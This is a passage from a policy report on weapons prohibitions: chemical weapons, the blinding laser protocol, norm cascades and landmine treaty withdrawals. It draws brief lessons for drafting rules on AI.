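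Iraq soon broke the promise. In March 1991 its helicopters dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on Shia rebels in the south, according to the American-led team that searched the country for weapons after 2003. It had not used gas a few weeks earlier against American and allied troops, who had threatened a devastating response. The protocol addresses war between states, so Iraq might have disputed that it covered a rebellion. But as in Ethiopia and China, the gas was used on people who could not retaliate.

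The conference may have done more for the treaty that followed. According to *Paris Conference calls for complete ban on chemical weapons*, the participants wanted to prevent any use of chemical weapons "by completely eliminating them" and called for an early convention. In 1992 the UN General Assembly recalled the Paris declaration when it commended the finished convention and called on all states to sign it. Bernauer, in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide published by the UN's disarmament research institute, described 1989 as a year of rapid developments in the talks. Other causes were stronger: the Soviet Union had accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, the Cold War was ending, and in 1991 the United States gave up its demand to keep some weapons for retaliation. Because diplomats already had a draft, a reaffirmation could add momentum to their work.

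### Destruction and inspection

The convention that states signed in Paris in January 1993 changed the rule in ways that earlier texts had not. Members may not make, hold or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, which ended the right to reply in kind. They must declare their stocks and factories and destroy them under the watch of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also visit civilian chemical plants. The Independent's *States sign ban on chemical weapons* reported that members had ten years to complete the destruction and that most Arab states had decided to stay out at first.

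The drafters also defined the weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, in a type and quantity suited to that use. Chlorine for treating drinking water is lawful, but it becomes a weapon when a soldier puts it in a bomb. The 1915 argument about cylinders would fail under this definition. The convention also settled the tear gas dispute by allowing riot control agents for policing and forbidding them as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers under a gas attack cannot tell at once whether the gas is lethal and may reply with something worse. The convention mentions herbicides only in one sentence of its preamble, which, in the text that PacLII reproduces, recognises that other agreements and principles forbid their use in war.

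By July 2023, when the United States finished, well past the deadline, members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared. Some of this destruction would have happened without the convention. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American stock in 1985, and Washington and Moscow agreed on deep cuts in 1990. But the United States had also begun making new weapons in 1987, and the convention permanently ruled out further production.

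Governments meanwhile kept reaffirming the older text. In the UN General Assembly's *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2004), 179 states, with none opposed, again called for strict observance and asked states with reservations to withdraw them, although those reservations were already pointless for members of the convention.

### Syria after 2013

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, a group of suburbs of Damascus, and killed between several hundred and 1,400 people. Al-Bab's *Quick guide to chemical weapons investigations in Syria* quotes the UN mission's finding of "clear and convincing evidence" that the rockets contained sarin. Syria had accepted the Geneva Protocol in 1968. Within weeks of the attack, under the threat of American air strikes and at Russia's urging, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It then handed over about 1,300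 tonnes of chemicals.

Syria did not give up gas. By April 2024 OPCW fact-finders had examined 74 alleged uses and concluded that chemical weapons were used, or probably used, in 20 of them. Chlorine accounted for 14 cases, sarin for three and mustard agent for three. The fact-finders had no mandate to say who was responsible. A joint UN-OPCW team had that mandate until 2017, when Russia blocked its renewal. In 2018 the convention's members voted to create an OPCW team to identify those responsible.

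That team has published five reports. The first, OPCW (2020), covers three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017 that affected at least 106 people. Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime* (2020) quotes the investigators' findings that Syrian aircraft dropped two sarin bombs and a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through a hospital roof. The investigators also blamed the air force for a chlorine attack on Saraqib in 2018, which affected 12 people (BBC, *Syrian air force behind 2018 chlorine attack on Saraqeb, OPCW finds*), and for another at Douma two months later, which killed 43 (Arab News, *Watchdog blames Syria's air force for deadly chlorine attack*, 2023). They attributed a 2015 mustard attack at Marea to the Islamic State group. The fifth report, OPCW (2026), covers Kafr Zeita, where a helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder in October 2016, injuring 35 named people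 and affecting dozens more. The investigators used the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's.

The sarin used in 2017 showed that Syria had kept some or made more. OPCW staff had suspected this for years, but the Syrian government decided what inspectors saw. Of 26 problems the staff raised with Syria's declaration, 19 were still unresolved in 2025, according to a UN Security Council record. The United Nations also reported more than 100 suspected sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared.

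That changed after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The new authorities gave the investigators full access for the first time. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, and documents, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In July OPCW members restored the voting rights they had taken from Syria in 2021, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November it destroyed a first missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), written for the state news agency.

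The stigma against chemical weapons did bring Assad penalties for using them. After chemical attacks, the United States fired missiles at Syria in 2017 and, with Britain and France, again in 2018, though conventional bombing had killed far more Syrians and brought no such response. Some critics concluded that singling out gas made other killing look tolerable. The penalties did not stop the chemical attacks while the government thought it was fighting for survival.

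### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia is a member of the convention and finished destroying the world's largest declared stock in 2017. Ukraine accuses it of using riot control agents on the battlefield thousands of times. The *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW, 2026) describes such use as limited in 2022 and much more frequent after Russian forces received a new type of gas grenade at the end of 2023. Drones drop the grenades into shelters, and the gas, which rarely kills by itself, drives soldiers into the open, where other weapons can kill them.

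OPCW teams visited Ukraine three times at its request. In the first report, OPCW laboratories found CS in a grenade and in the soil beside it (OPCW, 2024). They found it in every grenade collected for the second report (OPCW, 2025), and in grenades, soil, plants and, at very low levels, on the frame of a drone for the third. The teams' task was to determine whether the grenades came from the front line (Arms Control Today, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*), and none of them was asked who had used the gas.

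A Ukrainian investigation in November 2026 was the first to tie the tear gas CS to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). It examined a grenade dropped on a trench in September 2024, and investigators had found a video of a drop posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication, while the OPCW judged that Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards. Officials from 34 countries and the EU then called on Russia to stop, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026).

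The evidence on chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, is thinner. The US State Department accused Russia of using it in May 2024, and the Kremlin denied it. The three OPCW visits found CS. Aleshin (2026), in *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*, reported for Russian state television that Russia has made the same accusation against Ukraine, naming two dates in 2026.

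International statements have not visibly slowed the attacks. Ukraine had counted at least 4,600 by November 2024, when the OPCW first confirmed CS, according to FDD (2024), an American think tank. By November 2026 its count exceeded 14,000. The monthly average rose from about 140 before November 2024 to about 390 after it. Ukraine is a party to the war and may have become better at recording incidents, the same problem that distorts human rights scores. But even allowing generously for better recording, there is no sign of a decline.

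### Which steps changed conduct

Restating the ban alone has the weakest record. It came closest to working in 1939, when both sides feared a gas war and each wanted to know the other's intentions. It failed with Iraq in 1991 and has shown no result so far in Ukraine, where the side using chemical weapons expects no chemical retaliation and has already accepted heavy sanctions over the invasion. An announcement alone should fail under these conditions, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma.

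Clarifying the rule changed what governments could openly defend. Germany argued in 1915 that releasing gas from cylinders was lawful, and the United States argued in the 1960s that using tear gas was. Assad's government and Russia instead denied their use of chemical weapons. This helps because a government that denies using a weapon has to hide its orders, and a laboratory result can then embarrass it. But denial is easy when nobody has the power to establish who used the weapon, which is why the members' 2018 decision on Syria mattered and why Ukraine's allies now want the same for Russia.

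The ban's clearest physical effect came from destroying weapons under inspection, which left a Syrian government willing to use sarin with much less of it. After 2014 Syria attacked mostly with chlorine, which it could lawfully buy, and none of its attacks killed on the scale of Ghouta. The threat of air strikes may explain some of the difference. Syria also hid some munitions, which shows the limit of inspection when a government controls the sites.

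AI prohibitions could copy the convention's definition of a weapon by its purpose more easily than its inspections. Like chlorine, an AI model has many lawful uses, and a ban on one kind of software would invite the same sort of argument as the claim that a ban on gas projectiles didn't cover gas released from cylinders. But inspectors can weigh nerve agent and watch it burn, whereas a developer can copy a model in minutes, and a state can delete one copy in front of inspectors while keeping another.

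## The blinding laser ban: halting a weapon before it was fielded

Governments banned blinding lasers while the weapons were still mostly prototypes, whereas they agreed to ban every way of delivering gas only after it had killed tens of thousands of soldiers. On 13 October 1995 a conference in Vienna adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, the fourth protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). No army is publicly known to have equipped its troops with such weapons on a large scale since. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) presented the protocol as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons, which states discuss under the same convention. It is unclear whether the treaty deserves credit for this restraint, because the Pentagon cancelled the most advanced American programme eight days before the conference adopted the text.

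### Calling the weapon illegal, 1986 to 1991

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure distances and guide bombs. A beam of visible or near-infrared light can also blind a person, because the eye focuses it onto a tiny spot on the retina, making it about 100,000 times more intense and causing a burn that doctors cannot repair.

Sweden and Switzerland first tried something close to a declaratory prohibition. At the International Conference of the Red Cross in 1986, they proposed a resolution noting that using lasers to blind soldiers "may be considered already prohibited under existing international law". According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who followed the negotiations, a few states interested in such weapons objected, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction.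 The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the idea at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, and found the same indifference.

In an opinion that appears as the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), the US Army's lawyers concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful. The law of war forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and the lawyers compared laser blinding with other battlefield wounds, such as those from shell fragments, which also blind soldiers and often kill them. They saw no sense in protecting a soldier walking ten metres from a tank if a gunner could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it while measuring its distance with a laser. They also treated the failed proposals for a new rule as an admission that the weapon was legal, because states would not need a new rule if it were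 already illegal.

By that last argument, every request for a declaratory prohibition would be evidence against the rule it repeats. The argument is poor, since states often repeat rules they consider settled, as they did for gas in 1925. But it shows that a failed proposal can do harm, because opponents can cite the rejection.

The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to examine the medical and legal questions. Defenders of the weapon commonly argued that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill one. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, replied that conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, whereas blinded soldiers never do. At the last meeting, in April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether blinding soldiers with lasers was already illegal,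 but the vast majority wanted a specific rule and suggested adding a protocol to the CCW. The protocol that followed therefore clarified existing law on which competent lawyers had disagreed.

### From contract to cancellation

Most of the decisive events happened within ten months of 1995.

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | At the last preparatory meeting, only the United States opposes having a protocol at all |
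| Spring | Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offers the ZM-87 laser at an arms fair in the Philippines |
| May | Human Rights Watch publishes details of ten American laser programmes |
| 31 July | 51 members of Congress write to Defense Secretary William Perry against deliberate blinding |
| 31 August | The US military awards a production contract for the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) |
| 1 September | Perry prohibits lasers designed to blind and supports negotiations on a ban |
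| 25 September | The Vienna conference opens |
| 5 October | The Pentagon orders an end to the LCMS; negotiators settle the protocol's wording |
| 12 October | The Pentagon announces the cancellation |
| 13 October | The conference adopts the protocol |

Doswald-Beck's article puts the Pentagon's announcement in October 1996. This must be a misprint, since the article itself appeared in June of that year.

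At the January meeting, the American delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits" (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). In February, President Clinton told members of Congress that negotiating on lasers would distract from landmines, the conference's main subject.

The Chinese sale weakened the case for waiting. Norinco advertised in a leaflet that the ZM-87 could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and claimed that it could injure them at two to three kilometres. Doswald-Beck thought the publicity helped the campaign, because officials could no longer treat the weapon as a distant prospect.

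In May Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American laser programmes, including the LCMS, a laser fitted to an M-16 rifle. The US Army said that the LCMS could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). It planned to buy about 2,500 in a programme worth $275 million. Peters puts the August contract at $16.8 million for 50 weapons and 25 low-power training versions, while Arkin puts it at $12 million for 20.

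Perry's statement the next day prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision". In *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a second report published that month, Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that officials had drafted it to protect the LCMS. The army described the LCMS as a weapon against optical equipment, and its lawyers had written in 1994 that even a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not affect it.

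The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS anyway, five weeks after awarding the contract. A spokesman said Perry wanted to take the lead in Vienna by "swearing off" lasers intended to blind people, hoping to stop the weapon from spreading.

### What the protocol forbids

Article 1 of the protocol forbids using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The phrase came from Perry's policy, and the American delegation proposed it two days into the conference. Delegates disagreed about the word "specifically". The Americans said it covered a weapon if blinding was one of its functions, while the French delegate thought it meant "exclusively". On the French reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose. The ICRC urged delegates to write the American meaning into the text, and the delegates added wording that covers weapons whether blinding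 is their "sole combat function" or just one of them. This closed a loophole like the one that the words "sole object" had left in the 1899 gas declaration.

The protocol protects only "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Article 3 also exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral" effect of legitimate military lasers, including those used against optical equipment. But a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person using them, because the lenses concentrate the light, and leaves the binoculars undamaged. The text can be read as either allowing or prohibiting this. Doswald-Beck and Peters argue that such blindness is direct rather than incidental, so the exemption doesn't cover it. Arkin read the letter of the protocol as protecting only the naked eye.

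The ICRC had wanted to prohibit blinding itself as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain objected that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. Germany replied that governments should worry more about their own soldiers being blinded. Most delegations would have accepted the ICRC's rule, but the conference sought consensus, so a few states could block it. Article 2 instead requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when they use any laser system, including by training their forces.

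The protocol also bans transferring the weapon to anyone. Austria argued for this because a member could otherwise sell the weapon to a state outside the treaty. This extended existing law, which didn't clearly prevent a country from exporting a weapon whose legality was in dispute.

Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate, and the committee's chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. A member can therefore develop, build and store blinding lasers without breaking the protocol, and nobody inspects its laboratories. Inspection would be difficult anyway, because a rangefinder's technical specifications may differ little from a weapon's. Delegates also ran out of time to adopt an Austrian proposal that states consult each other about compliance problems.

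The drafters defined blindness as visual acuity below 20/200 on a standard eye test. A person below that threshold cannot see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 200. A specialist on laser injuries told delegates that the test measures blurred vision, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a figure so that they could establish a violation, and one said that its weapons designers needed a figure. Designers can work to a number more easily than to the general rule against unnecessary suffering.

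### How much the treaty caused

The Pentagon ordered an end to the LCMS before the protocol existed, so the treaty's legal force cannot have caused the cancellation. The protocol entered into force only in July 1998, and the United States did not join until 2009. Campaigners and members of Congress had already pushed the Pentagon into a policy review, and the American delegation then carried the resulting policy into the treaty. On this evidence, the protocol mostly recorded a change that the United States had already made.

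The negotiations deserve more credit than the treaty for the change in American policy. Perry announced his policy three weeks before the conference, where the United States would have had to defend its opposition in public. The spokesman also mentioned the talks when explaining why the LCMS was cancelled. Without a conference, the Pentagon could have continued its review while the army took delivery of its first weapons. A comparison of American conduct before and after the United States joined the protocol would miss this effect, since the change came 14 years earlier.

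The protocol's text also helped keep the policy in place. On 1 November 1995 an army lawyer, W. Hays Parks, wrote that states in Vienna had not agreed that blinding an individual enemy soldier was illegal. Peters explains that this implied the protocol prohibited only mass blinding. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans protested to Perry the following April. Perry replied in May that the protocol contained no exception for blinding individual soldiers. He acknowledged that it allowed production, but said the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using". Without the protocol, Leahy and Evans could have cited only a policy statement, which a later secretary could have withdrawn.

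Sceptics can answer that governments gave up little. A blinding laser needs a clear line of sight, and its operator may not know whether the beam has hit anyone. By one estimate, the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding any. It had already cancelled two programmes, in 1983 and 1986, when no ban was in prospect. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. In terms of the earlier model, the gain from the weapon (b) was small, so a modest loss of standing (R) was enough to make the Pentagon abstain.

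This objection is strong, but some of the evidence comes from people with a reason to play down the weapon's value. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, and Lodal was justifying a decision the Pentagon had already made. The army had wanted 2,500 of the weapons, and the Marine Corps ranked a similar laser fourteenth among 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat. The weapon probably had some military value, though not enough for senior officers to defend it in public.

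### Conduct since 1995

The ZM-87's later history is unclear. By mid-1996 there were signs that Norinco had withdrawn it from the market, according to Doswald-Beck. The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns* reports that the company made 22 and apparently sold some abroad. Such a small production run fits the view that the ban worked, but the weapon may just have sold badly. Geibel (2003), in *Air Defense*, put the price at $1 million each. Space & Defense describes the ZM-87 as reportedly fielded in the early 1990s, and British warships had carried a laser sight to dazzle pilots a decade earlier. The claim that states banned blinding lasers before they were fielded is therefore true only if "fielded" means widely used.

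Observers suspected the ZM-87 in two later incidents. In 1997 a Canadian pilot and an American naval officer suffered apparently lasting eye injuries while photographing a Russian merchant ship from a helicopter off Washington state, but nobody confirmed that the ship carried a laser. In 2003 laser sensors went off on two American helicopters near the border between North and South Korea. Geibel thought North Korea might have acquired ZM-87s, but the sensors could not identify the laser model.

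China joined the protocol in November 1998. Its companies have since sold several rifle-sized lasers, including one whose maker says it blinds people for ten to sixty seconds, according to *The National Interest*. The War Zone's *No, China Probably Hasn't Built a Laser Assault Rifle* notes that Chinese sellers are careful to say such weapons have no lasting effect. But in December 2015 a Chinese military newspaper described soldiers' new equipment as "blinding laser weapons". A US State Department official told the Washington Free Beacon that the weapons appeared to violate the protocol.

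The ban has clearly influenced how sellers describe these lasers, but its effect on the hardware is harder to judge. Doswald-Beck warned that any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one. A dazzler's legality may therefore depend on its power, its safety controls and its distance from the target. American and British troops used dazzlers to stop drivers at checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan.

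Dazzling has continued in peacetime too. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of pointing military-grade lasers at its aircraft, slightly injuring the eyes of two pilots. China denied it. In February 2023 a Chinese ship aimed a laser at a Philippine coast guard vessel, and VERA Files' *China outlaws of the sea* accused China of breaking the protocol. The protocol forbids weapons designed to cause permanent blindness and does not mention dazzling, so the accusation goes beyond its text. The CCW also applies to armed conflict, and the delegates in Vienna did not adopt Austria's proposal to cover peacetime as well.

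Members have been slow to address this gap. At a 2022 webinar held by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch suggested that fear of reopening negotiations had kept them from discussing the protocol in depth.

Militaries have meanwhile invested in much more powerful lasers that burn through drones and missiles. Israel has used one in combat, according to Liu's *Israel claims laser weapon use in real combat*, and Britain awarded a £316 million contract for a naval version in November 2025, according to Janes. In April 2026, Rahmi, Danial and Susanti argued in *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV Certain Conventional Weapons Convention* that the protocol could cover China's equivalent, the LY-1, because its makers can foresee that it may blind people. Their argument must overcome the protocol's phrase "specifically designed" and its exemption for incidental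 blindness. Their reasoning might also extend the protocol to rangefinders, which the drafters took great care to protect.

Matheson told the webinar that the protocol's narrow scope helped win over reluctant states, which could accept it without giving up any laser they valued.

### Consequences for AI rules

The 1986 draft resolution would have required governments to accept that blinding lasers might already be illegal, and it failed. The protocol does not address the earlier law, so Swedish and American lawyers could both accept it while still disagreeing about whether the weapons were lawful before 1995. This approach could suit disputed AI uses such as mass surveillance, because governments could agree to stop a practice without admitting that they had been breaking the law. But unlike the Genocide Convention, such an agreement would give courts little help with past conduct.

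Drafters of AI prohibitions would find the laser ban's timing harder to copy. In 1995 a Chinese company had just put a blinding laser on sale, which made the danger believable, but no army yet depended on one. Many of the disputed AI uses, such as hiring tools and facial recognition, already have paying customers, who would lose more from a ban than the Pentagon lost with the LCMS. The closest parallels are AI uses that developers have demonstrated but few customers rely on.

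A test based on design would cover an app that a company builds to clone voices without consent, even if the app also had a harmless function. It would not cover a general-purpose model that a fraudster uses to do the same, just as the protocol does not ban rangefinders that can blind.

For lasers with lawful uses, the protocol relies on the duty to take precautions. Delegates said informally that this could include replacing existing rangefinders with eye-safe ones, which some states had begun to do. An equivalent AI rule could require developers of general-purpose models to take feasible steps to prevent a named harm, for example by making their models refuse to imitate a real person's voice without proof of consent. This duty would go beyond existing law in many countries.

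## Norm cascades: when repetition by some states moves the rest

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland found hardly any government willing to say that blinding lasers might already be illegal, but in 1995 a conference agreed to ban them. The best-known theory of how support for a rule spreads like this is Finnemore and Sikkink's, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for a certain kind of actor, such as a state, and argue that once enough states have accepted a norm, others adopt it quickly because the first ones did. If they are right, a declaration could matter even when its first signatories already complied with it, because their signatures would help to bring in governments that did not.

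### From campaigners to habit

Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the development of a norm. In the first, emergence, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt it. One campaigner was Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the Red Cross, which pressed for a treaty to protect the wounded and those who treat them. Finnemore and Sikkink think empathy and belief in a cause are the only plausible motives for much of this work.

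In the second stage, the norm cascade, governments adopt the norm even without pressure from their own citizens. States that already accept it press the others with praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that leaders give in because they want legitimacy, a sense of belonging, and esteem from others and in their own eyes. Legitimacy is at stake because citizens judge a government partly by what other countries say about it. The review of 224 treaty studies fits this account, since the treaties that worked seemed to work through social pressure. In the last stage, internalisation, officials follow the norm out of training and habit, and hardly anyone debates it, as is now the case with the rule against attacking medics.

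Women's suffrage is a clear example of a norm cascade. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930, all under strong pressure from campaigners at home. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years, some with no domestic campaign.

Finnemore and Sikkink propose that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states have adopted it, which in 1930 meant about twenty states. They call this a tentative hypothesis and add that some states matter more than others. A state is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. Britain and France were critical to a landmine ban because they made landmines, while a country with no mines was not.

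A restatement has an advantage when a norm is first emerging, because new norms spread more easily when campaigners can tie them to accepted ones, as the ban on gas drew on the older ban on poison. Writing a norm down also makes clear what counts as a breach. But once a rule is settled, the cascade is over. Nearly every state already accepts the ban on indiscriminate attacks, so a declaration repeating it cannot win many new adherents. At most, governments can spread the view that the ban covers a particular AI use, or the habit of objecting when someone breaks it.

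### Why one state can stop a cascade

Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars had not explained why norms tip when they do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already offered a way to think about this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Granovetter was thinking of crowds, but the model also works for states.

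Suppose each of 100 states will sign a declaration once a certain number of others have signed. That number, the state's threshold, is 0 for the first state, 1 for the second, and so on up to 99. The first state signs, its signature is enough for the second, those two are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 sign. If the second state's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first state still signs, but every other state is waiting for at least two signatures, so the total stays at one. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

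Let F(x) be the number of states with a threshold of x or lower. When x states have signed, F(x) are willing to sign, and the process stops as soon as F(x) = x. In the original group, F(x) is x + 1 until all 100 have signed, so another state is always ready. In the altered group, F(1) = 1, so the process stops after one state signs. Campaigners could restart the cascade by persuading one of the two states with threshold 2 to sign early. The other would then follow, and eventually all 100 would sign.

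The number of states that have signed a declaration doesn't show how many signatures the others are waiting for. Suppose 30 of 100 states have signed. If the other 70 will each sign once 34 states have, four more signatures will bring in everyone. If they are each waiting for 90, campaigners could win 40 more signatures one by one without starting a cascade, so a third of states is not a tipping point in that case. The 22 leaders who signed the text on frontier AI in September 2026 represent about 11% of UN members, but we can't tell from that share whether a cascade is close.

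Governments don't follow thresholds this strictly. After an election, for example, a new minister may sign before the usual number of other states have done so, which can prompt states that were waiting for one more signature. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less dependent on single thresholds and therefore easier to predict. They also examined how a group can act together despite having little interest in the result, so the states on a long list of signatories may not care much about the prohibition.

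Governments also have separate thresholds for signing a declaration and for changing what they do. Suppose 60 of 100 states have no use for a weapon, and the other 40 would give it up only if 70 states went without it. All 100 might sign a declaration against the weapon because others were signing, without any of them changing what they do. The 60 would still go without the weapon, and the 40 would keep it because the threshold of 70 had not been met.

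### Landmines before and after 1997

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or touches a wire, whether that person is a soldier or a child. The law of war already forbade armies to lay mines indiscriminately. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 went much further, so it is an extension in this report's terms. Its members may not use, make, store or transfer these mines at all and must destroy the ones they have.

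Finnemore and Sikkink used the landmine treaty as a recent example of a cascade. By May 1997, 60 states, again about a third, supported a ban. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states ratified the treaty that December, but this is a mistake. The treaty opened for signature on 3 December, as the demining charity MAG notes, and some 120 governments signed within days. Ratification, which binds a state, came later, and the treaty entered into force in March 1999.

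The table compares the number of supporters with what governments did. The recent membership figures come from MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), and the other recent figures from Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's yearly survey.

| Measure | 1990s | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Governments behind a full ban | 60 in May 1997 | 162 treaty members |
| Governments that make the mines or have not ruled it out | More than 50 had made them | 12, of which four appear to be active |
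| Stocks | Most armies held them | 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines |
| Exports | Common until the middle of the decade | Rare, though the United States announced two transfers to Ukraine in 2024 and Iran advertised mines for sale |
| Use by governments | Roughly a dozen a year at the end of the decade | Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, with signs of use by Ukraine |

States clearly changed their conduct along with their words. The destroyed stocks are the best evidence that the treaty caused some of this change, because a government that only wanted to look good could have signed a declaration and kept its mines. But members were not a random sample of states, because governments that expected to need mines tended to stay out, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. By most estimates, Russia alone held more than 20 million mines.

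Some scholars think the norm reached these states anyway. Richard Price argued in 2004 that governments outside the treaty were beginning to act and speak as if it applied to them, and Adam Bower made a fuller case in his 2017 book *Norms Without the Great Powers*. The United States stopped making antipersonnel mines in 1997 and has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. Finnemore and Sikkink took American officials' efforts to justify an exception for Korea as evidence of the norm's influence, since states rarely have to justify using an ordinary weapon. China has not joined the treaty but has voted for General Assembly resolutions that support it.

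The evidence that the treaty restrains states outside it is weaker for wars than for peacetime. The United States stopped exporting these mines in 1992, so the treaty cannot be the reason, although campaigners were already active. India and Pakistan laid mines along their border in the crisis of 2001 and 2002, when war looked likely. Myanmar's army never stopped laying them, and Landmine Monitor reports that it has laid more in the past two years. American presidents tightened, loosened and tightened the policy again between 2014 and 2022, and the transfers to Ukraine came when that country was short of soldiers and losing ground. States outside the treaty have shown restraint most reliably where they had little use for mines.

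### Five withdrawals

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia. Finland announced in April that it also planned to leave. All five countries border Russia, and all had left by the end of February 2026. They were the first members to do so, according to the Mines Advisory Group.

Finland has gone furthest in public. It destroyed about a million mines after joining the mine ban treaty in 2012, and it now plans to restore that stock by buying about a million more, at a cost of some $110 million (程, 2026, *芬蘭擬佈百萬枚反人員地雷! 2030年代前恢復禁雷公約前庫存*). The army hopes to begin production in 2028 and will train every conscript to lay mines, though the government says it does not intend to lay any in peacetime. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) connects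 the plan with Russia's rebuilding of its forces near NATO's northern flank. Four months before the plan became widely known, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked states to "recommit" to ending the production, use and transfer of mines (Global Issues, 2026, *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty*). His appeal, a restatement addressed to governments that were leaving or had left the treaty, had no visible effect on Finland.

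In the terms of the earlier model, these governments' gain from mines (b) rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The loss of standing (R) did not rise as much, partly because they left together and their NATO allies did not punish them. They had not internalised the ban in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, since their parliaments openly debated it and voted to leave. The treaty still forced a public debate, and it delayed them briefly because each government gave the required six months' notice. Finland, for example, could not lawfully acquire new stocks until January 2026.

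Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty in the same way, because a member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. In 2025 the Ukrainian government instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step Landmine Monitor calls unlawful. The drafters had foreseen that states would want to leave once they were fighting, but the clause they wrote did not stop Ukraine from announcing a suspension.

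Threshold models also work in reverse, because each departure can make the next one easier. By November 2026 no sixth state had withdrawn, and Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands had recently joined. These new members are hardly critical states, though Lebanon has long had mines on its southern border.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) connects new use, production and acquisition of mines with the 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the highest total since 2020. That total is a poor measure of whether governments keep the ban. Syria's casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, largely because civilians returned to places mined years earlier, according to the Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar's 1,891 casualties are better evidence of current conduct, since both sides in its civil war lay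 mines widely.

### Cyberspace: a restatement that every state accepted

Cyberattacks provide a more direct test of what happens when governments simply restate existing law. In 2013 a UN group of experts from 15 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. Few lawyers had doubted this, but some governments had avoided saying it.

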